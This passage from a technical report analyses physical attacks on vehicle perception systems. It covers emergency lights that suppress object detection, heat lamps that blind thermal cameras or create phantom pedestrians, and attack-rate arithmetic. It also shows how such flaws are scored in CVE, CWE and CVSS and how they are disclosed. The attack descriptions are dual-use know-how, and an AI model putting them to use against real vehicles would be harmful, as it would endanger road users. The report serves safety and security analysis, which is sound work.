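ISO 21448 also defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. Whatever made the sign look like a car is the triggering condition, and the model's poor accuracy is the insufficiency. In the billboard test, the sign in the advertisement was the triggering condition, the recognition model had the insufficiency, and the stop was the hazardous behaviour.

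The standard also weakens Tesla's reply that Autopilot is for attentive drivers, because its scope includes misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee. ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep instead of monitoring a hands-free system, and treats this as misuse that doesn't cause a hazard but makes it harder to control. A maker who chooses the safety classification therefore still has to consider inattentive drivers.

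### Where ISO 21448 stops

The safety classification is hard to apply when the trigger is deliberate. ISO 21448 does not apply to "cybersecurity threats" or to deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Its definition of misuse excludes using the system with the intention to cause harm. A table in the standard's introduction assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

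A supplier could fairly argue that ISO 21448 covers a projected image, because the image is part of the car's surroundings, which the same table places within the standard along with weather and electromagnetic interference. That argument does not extend to the person holding the projector, whose behaviour engineers cannot estimate with any method in the standard.

The table's wording creates a second difficulty, because it refers attacks elsewhere when they exploit *vulnerabilities*. If the maker's safety team excludes an attack because it is deliberate, and its security team excludes the same attack because the flaw is only a performance limitation, not a vulnerability, neither team analyses it.

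### Emergency lights

Flashing emergency lights can disrupt a car by chance or on purpose, so an attack and a safety shortcoming could easily be confused. US safety regulators investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but the technical causes remained unclear.

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, tested whether the lights themselves could be part of the explanation. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a Honda Civic with red and blue flashing lights on its roof, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four publicly available recognition models on the video. With the lights off, the models detected the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence rose and fell, and in three of the models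 it dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames it went from 0.98 to 0.03. A system that ignores detections below, for example, 0.5 would have missed the car in such frames.

The lights caused these swings. In a test with a blue light, the models' confidence fluctuated about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured the same rhythm. The effect also appeared with six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone. It was strongest in the dark, where one model's confidence fell as low as 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight.

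Detection depended heavily on the pattern and colour of the lights. With blue lights, one model still detected the car in about 90% of frames at a strict confidence threshold of 0.9. With red and blue lights, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Three tracking programs failed to make up for the lost detections. The lights flashed 1.3 times a second, or about once every 18 frames on that test's camera, so the lost detections probably came in runs, which trackers handle poorly.

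Feldman and colleagues showed that an ordinary, legal object can make common recognition models stop detecting a parked car. Their study does not show what caused the Tesla crashes. They had no access to Tesla's recognition model or the crash recordings, and they could not explain why the cars' radar had not prevented the collisions.

They describe two threats from the same flaw. In the unintentional case, a distracted driver approaches an ambulance at night. In the intentional case, someone switches on emergency lights beside a road, at random or when a particular car approaches. The researchers did not stage such an attack, but they bought their lights online, and an attacker could do the same. They compare the flaw to Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips in which repeatedly reading one row of memory can change data in neighbouring rows. Rowhammer was a reliability problem until attackers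 learned to cause these changes deliberately and used them to break into computers.

The replies to their report showed the same split between safety and security. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, answered in safety terms, saying it knew of systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but wrote that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program". Its security programme therefore declined a flaw that ISO 21448 would cover only if nobody intended harm.

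### Heat and thermal cameras

Most triggers are more clearly accidental or deliberate than an ambulance's lights. In *The Heat is On*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues report three flaws in thermal cameras. The flaws range from one that everyday traffic partly triggers by itself to one that almost requires an attacker. They tested three cameras of the kind used on cars and drones, and their only attack tool was a $20 ceramic lamp for heating terrariums. Its heat shows up clearly on a thermal camera but is invisible to people.

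#### Equalisation

A thermal camera distinguishes about 16,000 or more levels of heat and has to fit them into the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary picture. Many cameras do this unevenly, so that a large, uniform background doesn't use up most of the levels. They count how many pixels have each intensity and cut off any count above a fixed limit. In a varied scene, no count may reach the limit. The camera then falls back on a simple linear scale, which, leaving out a constant factor, is:

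brightness = 255 × (intensity − lowest intensity) ÷ (highest intensity − lowest intensity)

A single very hot object stretches this scale. Take invented intensities of 7,000 for the coldest point, 7,400 for a pedestrian and 7,500 for the hottest point:

255 × 400 ÷ 500 = 204

The pedestrian is bright. Now add a lamp with an intensity of 15,000:

255 × 400 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 13

The pedestrian appears almost black in the image, although their temperature has not changed. With the real lamp at 240°C, Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured a 91% drop in the pedestrian's brightness when the lamp was two metres from the camera and a 50% drop at 20 metres.

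Ordinary traffic scenes often meet one of the two triggering conditions. The researchers found that, at a typical limit of 2,500, 19% of scenes in one thermal dataset, and 35% and 61% in two others, were varied enough to cause the linear behaviour. A pedestrian disappears only if the scene also contains a very hot object.

In a road test, the researchers drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. Three recognition models missed the pedestrian in 100% of cases with one camera, in at least 93% with another, and in 43% to 78% with a third. These figures are probably close to a worst case. For earlier outdoor tests, they had adjusted one camera's limit to imitate a varied scene, and they presumably kept that setting on the road.

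#### Calibration and reflections

Thermal cameras also recalibrate every few minutes by estimating the error of each pixel and subtracting it from later images. If something hot is in view then, the camera subtracts too much, and a dark patch stays in the image after the object has gone. Sunlight or a motorcycle exhaust can cause this by accident. An attacker can give the hot object a human outline so the patch looks like a pedestrian. With the three cameras on a car driving at 40 km/h, such patches produced false pedestrians at least 91.8%, 83.6% and 55.1% of the time, respectively.

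The remaining flaw is in the lens, where heat from a strong source reflects and produces a faint copy of the source, with the same shape, on the opposite side of the image. Such reflections occur naturally, but one shaped like a person would be a rare coincidence. The attack that exploits this flaw was the weakest in motion. At only 2.5 km/h, it fooled one model 76% of the time and the other two 28% and 24%.

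In all of these tests, the researchers measured only the recognition models' outputs, so the results do not show whether a complete car would have braked. They do show that "natural or malicious" is a poor way to sort flaws, because a hot exhaust and a heat lamp can cause errors through the same equalisation step. Flaws differ in how likely they are to be triggered by chance.

### Why the cause changes the risk

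Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. For a performance limitation, they can estimate the probability from driving data. But an attacker chooses when and where the triggering condition occurs, which can make the estimate useless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 10 million km a day and that a natural trigger makes one of its cars brake for no reason once in 100 million km:

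10,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.1 events a day

That is one event every ten days, which the maker might consider acceptable. Now suppose that an attacker reproduces the trigger at a site that the fleet's cars pass 20,000 times a day, and that it works 10% of the time:

20,000 × 0.10 = 2,000 events a day

The flaw and the cars are the same, but the number of events is 20,000 times higher. If only a tenth of the passing cars belonged to the affected fleet, there would still be 200 events a day.

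More test driving would not reveal this. By a standard statistical rule, a maker that drove 300 million km without an event could be 95% confident that the natural rate was below one in 100 million km. The fleet would cover that distance in a month. The result would be sound, but it would not measure what happens at the attacker's site.

The safety engineer can fairly reply that the calculation assumes an attacker, and an attack that never takes place adds nothing to the risk. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for two EU bodies by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, described the known attacks on cars' AI as limited to theory and controlled experiments. The 16 Tesla crashes, however, were real.

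Even very rare attacks can change the balance, though. In the example, an attacker who is active one day in 20,000, or about one day every 55 years, matches the natural rate. Nobody knows whether real attackers are active more or less often than that. Attackers also respond to published methods and new defences, so past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones. Security analysts therefore usually rate how difficult an attack is without estimating its frequency.

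Attackers can also combine conditions that rarely coincide. Suppose that 19% of scenes are varied enough to trigger the thermal camera's linear scale, and that a very hot object is close to a pedestrian in one scene in 10,000 (an invented figure). If the two are independent, both occur in about one scene in 53,000. An attacker can create both by choosing a suitable street and bringing a hot lamp, and can also choose the hour. According to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on thermal perception, driving systems often rely more on thermal detections when the ordinary camera's image is too dark, which is when a false detection does the most damage.

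### Safety only, security only, or both

Treating these flaws purely as safety problems directs money towards accidents that are already happening, and a safety finding can lead to a recall. But this approach doesn't account for an attacker. A flaw whose trigger is rare in nature can pass every safety test, and a team that relies on average rates has no reason to look further. Such a team would probably never make a human-shaped reflection in a thermal lens a top priority.

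Treating these failures purely as security problems overlooks accidents. A security team assessing the emergency lights might give them a low priority, since an attacker flashing red and blue lights at traffic would attract attention and has easier ways to cause harm. The team might also choose a remedy that only works against attackers, such as restricting the sale of emergency lights, which would not help a car approaching a real ambulance.

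The remaining option, analysing one weakness under both headings, is the one the evidence supports best. It takes more work, since two teams have to study the same flaw, and their remedies can conflict. For example, cross-checking between sensors protects against phantoms but can cause the accidents that Nassi warned about. These conflicts exist whichever label a maker chooses, but a joint analysis at least reveals them before the car is on the road.

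ISO 21448's bibliography includes a 2018 paper by Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui on combining safety and security analysis through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts start from an outcome they want to prevent, such as a collision, and list the commands that could lead to it, such as "do not brake" when a vehicle is ahead. They then look for possible causes of each command, which can include a dirty lens, an ambulance's lights and an attacker's lights. Because the same analysis covers all of these causes, nobody has to decide at the start which department is responsible.

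The two analyses separate only when the team estimates likelihood and tests a remedy. For the emergency lights, the division might look like this:

| | Safety analysis | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An ambulance parked on a dark road | Lights that someone has placed beside a road |
| Likelihood | How often cars meet emergency vehicles at night | What the lights cost, who can reach the site, who would notice |
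| Acceptable result | Missed vehicles stay below a set rate | An outsider cannot make the car miss a vehicle with cheap equipment |
| Test of the remedy | Recordings of real emergency vehicles | Unusual positions, and flash patterns chosen to defeat the remedy |

Feldman and colleagues partly accounted for an attacker. They retrained recognition models on night-time pictures with artificial flashes in random places, partly to imitate an attacker who puts a light in a tree or on the ground, and added software that removes glare. On videos of real emergency vehicles, one model's average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71. But they did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, arguing that nobody can add adversarial patterns to emergency lighting. That argument is doubtful because their own experiments showed that the flash pattern affects how often the model stops detecting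 the car, and an attacker can choose the pattern.

The thermal-camera study came closer to a joint test. Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the equalisation step to exclude extreme heat sources, and a model then detected a pedestrian beside the lamp at least 96% of the time. They also ran the new version on 565 ordinary pictures containing harmless heat sources such as sunlight, and the pictures came out almost unchanged.

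Both kinds of analysis depend on somebody finding the triggering condition. Once safety engineers have thought of a condition, they can test it. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*, for example, describes how to turn a condition such as a partly hidden traffic sign into a series of simulated drives. Finding the conditions is harder, and Wan (2025) noted in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, that no mature method existed for doing so systematically. Security researchers search for these conditions all the time, so a safety team that dismisses their reports as far-fetched loses a free source of test cases.

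When the two analyses disagree about how serious a flaw is, the team should keep both ratings and act on the higher one. Averaging them would understate the urgency of the emergency lights, because few people would attack with them, and of the lens reflection, because it almost never happens by accident.

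## Recording and scoring the vulnerability

Once a team decides that a flaw is a vulnerability, it has to describe the flaw so that others can find it and compare it with other vulnerabilities. The team usually does this with a CVE identifier, a weakness type from the CWE catalogue and a CVSS severity score. These tools work best for coding errors in versioned software and are harder to apply to a circuit, a trained model or a radio standard. Public bodies have still published records of four flaws that are perception-based or closely related, though each record looks different from the others.

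| Flaw | CVE identifier | Weakness type | Severity, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometers disturbed by sound (2017) | None in the alert | None | None |
| Trained classifiers misled by their inputs (2020) | None | None | 0, with every field blank |
| Hard drives crashed by sound (2022) | CVE-2022-38392 | "n/a" | 5.3 |
| False aircraft in a collision-avoidance system (2025) | CVE-2024-9310 | CWE-807 | 6.1 |

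### Four public records

The oldest example is ICS-CERT's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), an alert that followed Trippel and colleagues' experiments with sound. ICS-CERT listed 20 models from five makers as possibly affected. Bosch, STMicroelectronics, InvenSense and Analog Devices had confirmed the flaws by then. Murata had not, which fits its chips' good results in the experiments. ICS-CERT called the problem "hardware design flaws" but also referred to "vulnerable" accelerometers, and warned that an attacker might gain some control over a device that relies mainly on unvalidated sensor data. The alert gave no CVE identifier or score. Companies had to check their parts against the list by hand to find out whether their products contained an affected chip.

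The 2020 record is the note on gradient descent that Spring and colleagues later discussed. CERT/CC numbered it VU#425163 in its own series and notified no suppliers because the note does not concern a particular product. However, one of its examples concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which CERT/CC wrote "had a demonstrated vulnerability" in March 2019, when stickers on a closed road made a car change lanes. CERT/CC added that researchers had shown similar attacks with projections in January 2020, and cited the phantom experiments. A public body that coordinates vulnerability reports has therefore used the word "vulnerability" for a perception-based attack on a car, although only in passing and without creating a record for the car.

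The hard-drive flaw is a useful comparison because the attack resembles the one on accelerometers. However, a hard drive does not measure its surroundings, so the flaw is not perception-based. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2022-38392* (2022), the music video for Janet Jackson's "Rhythm Nation" contains a resonant frequency of certain laptop drives from about 2005, and playing it nearby can crash the computer. Sophos' *Laptop denial of service via music* describes the remedy as a filter that always blocked the harmful frequencies. MITRE assigned the identifier, so at least one authority has treated sound as a way to exploit a vulnerability. But the record's supplier, product and version fields contain only "n/a", and the one reported product, a Seagate drive, is named in the description instead.

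The closest precedent for a perception-based attack comes from aviation. TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system, uses radio signals to detect nearby aircraft and shows them on a display. If one comes too close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), a security advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how an attacker could transmit false location data. This would make nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and could trigger a resolution advisory.

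CISA recorded this flaw as CVE-2024-9310 even though no mitigation was available and CISA considered an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. This is good evidence that neither fact prevents a flaw from getting an identifier. The case is less informative about cameras because TCAS signals carry digital messages, so forging them is more like forging data on a computer network than showing a picture to a car. The nearest equivalent among vehicle sensors is a counterfeit satellite signal.

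### One identifier or several

Some flaws affect many products because all of them follow the same specification. The CVE Program covers this situation in rule 4.2.14, under which the number of identifiers depends on whether anyone could use the specification securely:

- If there is a secure way to use it, each product known to be vulnerable must have its own identifier.
- If there is no secure way, all of them must share one.
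- If the authority is unsure, each known vulnerable product should have its own.

CISA gave the false-aircraft flaw a single identifier and named the affected item as the TCAS II standard, up to version 7.1. That fits the rule, because a manufacturer that followed the standard could not have avoided the flaw without a mitigation. Spring and colleagues note that a single identifier has the practical advantage of making clear that the standard's authors have to fix the problem.

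The same advisory covers a related flaw, CVE-2024-11166, in which an attacker impersonates a ground station and switches off the resolution advisories. Aircraft operators can fully fix this one by installing transponders that meet a newer standard or by replacing TCAS II with its successor, ACAS X. CISA still assigned only one identifier to it, which makes sense if the older standard is the vulnerable product and the newer one is its fixed version.

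Accelerometers should probably have many identifiers. They work on the same principle but do not share a specification that forces every maker to repeat the flaw, and some of Murata's chips resisted the sound. The filter and the amplifier also need separate repairs, and rule 4.2.11 recommends separate identifiers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently. In Trippel and colleagues' tests, the readings pointed to the filter in 15 models and to the amplifier in 13:

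15 + 13 = 28 identifiers at most

The authority would assign fewer identifiers if several models from one maker used the same circuit. It would also assign fewer if it could not tell whether the two flaws were independently fixable, because rule 4.2.12 then recommends a single identifier.

Satellite navigation is closer to the TCAS case. A receiver that uses only the traditional civilian signals cannot check where they come from, so the signal specification should probably have a single identifier. If Galileo's authentication services eventually provide a secure alternative, a Galileo receiver that ignores them would need its own identifier.

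For the phantom attacks, an authority would most likely create separate records for the Tesla and the Mobileye 630. Each record has to identify at least one product as "affected" or "unknown". "Unknown" is useful because researchers can afford to test only a few cars. A record could list one tested car as affected and others with the same camera as unknown until somebody investigates them. The record should also give the software version, since the maker may retrain the recognition model and change how the car responds.

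### An identifier for an algorithm or a trained model

Spring and colleagues considered a more radical option, assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning. In a thought experiment, they followed the consequences from discovery to response, first for an algorithm and then for a trained model.

Their example for the algorithm was CERT/CC's note on gradient descent. An earlier version of rule 4.2.14 supported assigning one identifier, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model by this method. They contrasted this with floating-point arithmetic, the standard way computers handle fractions. It produces known errors, but programmers know how to use it safely, so each program that mishandles it has its own vulnerability.

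An identifier for gradient descent would be difficult to act on. Security teams usually find vulnerable products with scanning software, which reads the version number of, for example, a web server and looks up the matching CVE identifiers. A scanner cannot detect how a supplier trained a model, and suppliers rarely disclose it. Spring and colleagues thought the identifier might exist without anyone ever connecting it to a product they owned. Owners who did make the connection would have no patch to install. They could only reconsider whether they needed the system and whether it had enough protection around it.

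A trained model is easier to treat as a product because it has a defined version and can remain in use for years. Spring and colleagues gave an imaginary identifier, "CVE-tee", to the T-shirt that hides its wearer from two recognition models. One of them, YOLOv2, had been available since 2016. But developers copy, convert and retrain public models. The other model, Faster R-CNN, for example, first appeared in one programming language, and developers later rebuilt it in several others. An authority would have to decide which of these versions were similar enough to share an identifier.

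The volume would be manageable, since Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred such identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 of all kinds in 2019. They were more concerned that researchers might stop publishing their models if they saw an identifier as a mark against their work.

For cars, identifying the finished product as vulnerable is more informative than identifying the algorithm or a public model. Attacks designed against public models mostly failed on commercial cars, so a vulnerability record for such a model would have wrongly suggested that most of those cars were affected. The record would still be useful to a company that had built the same model into a security camera.

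### Choosing a weakness type

Under CVE rule 5.1.7, a record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability and should take it from the CWE catalogue. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Three of them cover most perception-based attacks, although none fits perfectly.

CISA chose CWE-807, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", for the false aircraft. Most of the examples in MITRE's *CWE-807* come from websites. A site might store a visitor's role in a cookie, a small file on the visitor's own computer, and then trust it even though the visitor can change the role to "administrator". TCAS II similarly trusts a position that an outsider can make up. The phrase "security decision" is an awkward fit, because TCAS was built to prevent collisions, not to keep intruders out. CISA evidently thought that a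 safety decision was close enough. On the same reading, CWE-807 would also suit forged satellite signals and false lidar pulses.

The remedies MITRE recommends, encryption and integrity checks, do not transfer as well. They could work for radio messages, but a car cannot use them to authenticate a pedestrian its sensors detect.

CWE-1039 is the obvious choice for trained models. It covers automated recognition that does not properly handle inputs "modified or constructed" to cause a wrong result. The April 2026 version of MITRE's *CWE-1039* gives altered road signs and road markings as an example, so the catalogue does cover such attacks. The type also suits phantoms, because an attacker constructs the image and the model treats it as a real object. MITRE allows its use only after careful review, partly because the entry is broad and has no more specific types beneath it. An investigator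 should first look for a more exact cause, such as a missing check in the stereo-matching software.

Few records use CWE-1039. cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, a page on a site that collects CVE data, lists three, including one for a program that exposed users' credentials. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, from another public database, includes a flaw in Cisco's network filtering and one in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in without a password. The Windows Hello flaw, CVE-2025-26644, is the relevant one, because Microsoft acknowledged in April 2025 that an attacker could use an adversarial input to deceive the recognition system. But Windows Hello, like Apple's Face ID, has a security function, so it is a weak precedent for a camera that recognises stop signs.

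Attacks that use sound are harder to classify. The best match is CWE-1384, "Improper Handling of Physical or Environmental Conditions", which applies whether the conditions "occur naturally or are artificially induced". It therefore suits flaws that both accidents and attackers can trigger, such as the thermal cameras' response to heat. MITRE's *CWE-1384* lists radio interference, lasers and infrared light among the conditions, but not sound. The list is open-ended, though, and sound is a physical condition, so CWE-1384 would suit both the accelerometers and the hard drives, neither of which has a weakness type on record. MITRE again asks for careful review, because a narrower type under CWE-1384, such as the ones for overheating and voltage glitches, may fit better.

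It helps to read the individual records when searching for past cases by weakness type. In mid-2026, GCVE's *CWE-1384* listed seven records. One described a motorcycle anti-theft system that a thief could defeat by disconnecting wires, which is a reasonable match. Another described an email program that ran malicious code from a message, which has nothing to do with physical conditions. A count by type can therefore be too high, or too low if an authority filed a real sensor attack under another type.

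### Calculating a severity score

To calculate a CVSS base score, an analyst makes a set of judgements about the vulnerability. In version 3.1, each judgement except scope corresponds to a fixed number. CISA made these choices for the false aircraft:

| Question | CISA's choice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: how close must the attacker be? | Adjacent | 0.62 |
| Attack complexity: does success need special conditions? | High | 0.44 |
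| Privileges: does the attacker need an account or other access? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must a user help, for example by opening a file? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope: does the harm reach beyond the vulnerable component? | Changed (yes) | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | 0 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The first step combines the three losses:

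1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

For a changed scope, CVSS converts this into an impact score:

impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 3.99

The last term is almost zero here and matters only when the losses are greater. The first four answers in the table give the exploitability, which is higher for easier attacks:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 1.62

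The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 and rounded up to one decimal place:

1.08 × (3.99 + 1.62) ≈ 6.06, which becomes 6.1

This is medium severity under CVSS. If the attack required physical access to the equipment, the attack vector value would be 0.2 instead of 0.62, the exploitability would fall to 0.52, and the score would fall to 4.9.

Choosing a CVSS attack vector is awkward for attacks that use light or sound. CVSS offers four options: network, adjacent, local and physical. "Adjacent" covers short-range links such as Bluetooth, and "physical" means that the attacker has to touch or handle the device. Neither description mentions a loudspeaker or a projector. MITRE rated the hard-drive attack as physical, although the attacker only has to play a song near the computer. Rating it as adjacent would have raised its score from 5.3 to 7.4 and its severity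 from medium to high.

An analyst would face the same choice with a phantom stop sign. Assume that it has the same impact as the false aircraft and that the attacker needs no privileges or help from a user. The score then depends on two debatable answers:

| | High complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Adjacent | 6.1 | 7.4 |

"Adjacent" is the better choice for a projector, laser or loudspeaker, because the attacker never touches the car. The complexity depends on the attack. A projector aimed at a quiet road needs little preparation, whereas a false lidar pulse may have to match the sensor's timing to within nanoseconds. Two analysts could agree about what happened to the car and still publish scores 2.5 points apart, so an analyst should always publish the individual choices along with the score.

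The scores for gradient descent differ far more. Every scoring field in CERT/CC's note is blank, so its base score of 0 doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. Spring and colleagues tried to calculate a score. CVSS asks for a reasonable worst case, so they assumed a low-complexity attack over a network that could crash a car, causing high losses of both integrity and availability. The formula gives about 10.4, which CVSS limits to 10. They doubted that this was reasonable, because an algorithm has so many uses that nobody can say what its reasonable worst case is. They also expected most trained models to score above 9 by the same reasoning. If nearly every model gets a critical score, the score no longer helps a security team decide which one to deal with first.

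A high score also does not mean a flaw is hard to fix. Under CVSS 3.1, CISA gave 8.2 to the TCAS flaw that has a complete remedy, two points more than it gave the false-aircraft flaw, which has no remedy. The fixable flaw scores higher mainly because its attack is less complex.

### How the score treats injury

The base score has no term for injury or death. It measures harm only as loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which describe data and computer systems. CERT.hr's *CVE-2022-38392* (2022), the Croatian response team's copy of the hard-drive record, gives an impact of 4.0, the same as the false aircraft's 3.99 after rounding. By this measure, a song that crashes an old laptop is as harmful as a signal that could make pilots climb or descend to avoid an imaginary aircraft.

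One attack causes a high loss of availability and the other a high loss of integrity. CVSS assigns 0.56 to each loss, so the two final scores differ only because one attack is easier to carry out.

Defenders of CVSS can answer that the base score measures technical severity and that users are supposed to account for their own circumstances. Spring and colleagues agree that nobody should set priorities by the base score alone, but observe that many organisations rely heavily on it. They also mention complaints that CVSS does not suit industrial control systems, medical devices or robots. All of these can injure people, as can cars and aircraft.

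In 2023, FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0, which added two ways to record danger to people. The first is an optional field called Safety, which does not change the score. The supplier can set it to "present" if exploiting the vulnerability could cause major injuries or deaths, or to "negligible" if minor injuries are the worst result. The second is part of the environmental metrics, which an organisation fills in for its own use of the product. The organisation can rate the effect on the integrity or availability of other systems as "safety", a level above "high", and this can raise the score.

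CISA used neither option for the false aircraft. It assigned a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.0 and recorded no effect on any system beyond TCAS. This is hard to reconcile with its version 3.1 assessment, which recorded harm beyond the vulnerable component. If CISA had recorded no wider harm there either, the version 3.1 score would have been 5.3. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-9310 Detail* (2025), last modified in June 2026, shows CISA's version 4.0 score but no assessment by NIST. The 2026 motorcycle record also leaves the Safety field undefined, but this matters less because the flaw mainly helps thieves.

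If a doctored advertisement can stop a car in the road, the car maker would have good reason to set Safety to "present", since a driver close behind could be seriously hurt. The decision is harder for a chip maker because, as ICS-CERT pointed out in its alert, the effect of the accelerometer flaw depends on the device that contains the chip. A false reading is negligible in a step counter but could be fatal in a drone flying over a crowd. The chip maker can leave the field undefined, but then each company that uses the chip has to make its own assessment, which it can do only if the chip maker's record identifies the affected models.

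## Disclosing a flaw that may have no fix

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier about a flaw first and publishes after an agreed time, so the supplier can protect its customers before attackers learn of it. This works well for ordinary coding errors, including those in cars. VicOne's *From Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026), a blog post from the co-host of a car-hacking contest, describes seven flaws that contestants found in a Kenwood infotainment system. Kenwood released a firmware update on 21 July 2026, and the contest's other host published advisories with CVE identifiers eight days later.

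A supplier may have no fix to release for a perception-based attack. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied road patches with dirt-like marks that steer a lane-centring system out of its lane. They tried five defences that filter the camera image before the model processes it. At settings that left normal driving unharmed, the attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time despite these defences. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a traffic cone whose shape hides it from both camera and LiDAR. The best defence they tested, which smooths the sensor data, only cut the attack's success rate to 66%.

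A researcher who waits for a complete fix may wait for years. Disclosure still follows the usual steps of assembling the evidence, identifying the affected companies, choosing a contact, agreeing on a date and publishing. Each step changes, however, when many companies share the flaw and none can patch it within the usual 90 days.

### From evidence to publication

The Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG), which coordinates reports about vehicles, asks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy & Process* (2026) for the affected components and versions, clear steps for reproducing the problem, and details of any earlier contact with the manufacturer. When several companies' products share a flaw, the steps for reproducing it matter most, because most of the companies will be reading about somebody else's product. Sato and colleagues tested one lane-centring system, OpenPilot, and an engineer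 at another company could not tell from their results whether that company's cars would leave the lane. The report should include whatever the engineer needs to run the same test, such as the pattern or recordings of the sensor data.

Finding every affected company is fairly easy when they all use the same code, but harder when they share only a method. Cao and colleagues could test only Apollo and Autoware, because other companies do not give outsiders access to their systems. They reasoned that any company combining camera and lidar data with similar models might have the same flaw, so they contacted 31 companies developing or testing self-driving cars.

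*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a more selective approach to disclosure. The attack uses infrared light to change how a camera records a traffic sign. The researchers tested it on public recognition models, using cameras that contained Sony and OnSemi chips. The paper reports that they informed both chip makers, as well as Mobileye, Mercedes and Tesla, and sent them a proposed defence. These companies make the sensors, the recognition software and the finished cars, and any of them might be able to stop the attack.

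Sometimes the flaw is in a published design that no company owns. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on cars that share sensor data, in which a registered participant sends false data. The researchers attribute the flaw to the way such systems combine data. They planned to work with the maintainers of the open-source software they had tested before releasing any code. Maintainers can change the version that others copy, but they may not know which companies have already copied it.

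ASRG advises researchers to contact the manufacturer first. It offers to take over if the manufacturer does not respond, or if the researcher wants to remain anonymous, needs a CVE identifier or wants an impartial mediator. A national coordinator is often the better choice for a component that many industries use, such as the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues reported through ICS-CERT, because a researcher cannot know every product that contains the component.

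A safety regulator should also hear about a flaw that could injure people. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026), a study of software flaws in a brake controller, describes contacting the manufacturer before the technical analysis began and again near its end. Two of the three affected carmakers received the results, and the researchers also informed the US and Canadian road-safety authorities. A recall was already under way. For a perception flaw, telling the regulator has another benefit because regulators can investigate dangerous braking whether or not anyone calls the cause a vulnerability. The researcher's report is separate from any report the law requires from the manufacturer.

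Agreeing on a publication date is the hardest step. ASRG's standard period from report to publication is 90 days. The manufacturer should acknowledge the report within five working days. If it has not responded, ASRG sends a reminder on day 30, tries other people at the company on day 40, and on day 50 begins preparing to publish.

Ninety days is rarely enough to redesign a chip and may not be enough to retrain and test a recognition model. But if the researcher agrees to wait for a fix, a supplier that has none can postpone publication indefinitely. A better agreement gives the supplier 90 days to find out which of its products are affected, decide whether to restrict a feature, and write a warning for customers. The supplier can announce any later hardware redesign separately.

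In practice, the academic calendar often determines when a flaw becomes public. Sato and colleagues began telling companies in early August 2020 and posted a preprint in September, so the companies had less than two months before the work was online. The researchers had already presented an early version as a conference poster.

Publication should identify the products the researchers tested, others that may be affected, when the attack works and what precautions are possible. If no fix exists, it should state that plainly. The CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy, but a numbering authority must publish a CVE record within 72 hours of making the CVE identifier public. The authority should update the record if a fix becomes available. Conferences also put some pressure on researchers. USENIX, a computing association, expected authors submitting to its 2025 vehicle-security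 conference to minimise harm and follow responsible disclosure.

### What companies replied

Sato and colleagues contacted 13 companies developing lane-centring systems. Ten replied that they had started investigating, according to the project page for *Dirty Road Can Attack*, and some met with the researchers. UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research*, published after the August 2021 conference and a year after the first contact, gives the same figures. Cao and colleagues told 31 companies about their attack, and 19 had replied by 18 May 2021, according to the project page for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Most were still investigating whether and how much the attack affected them.

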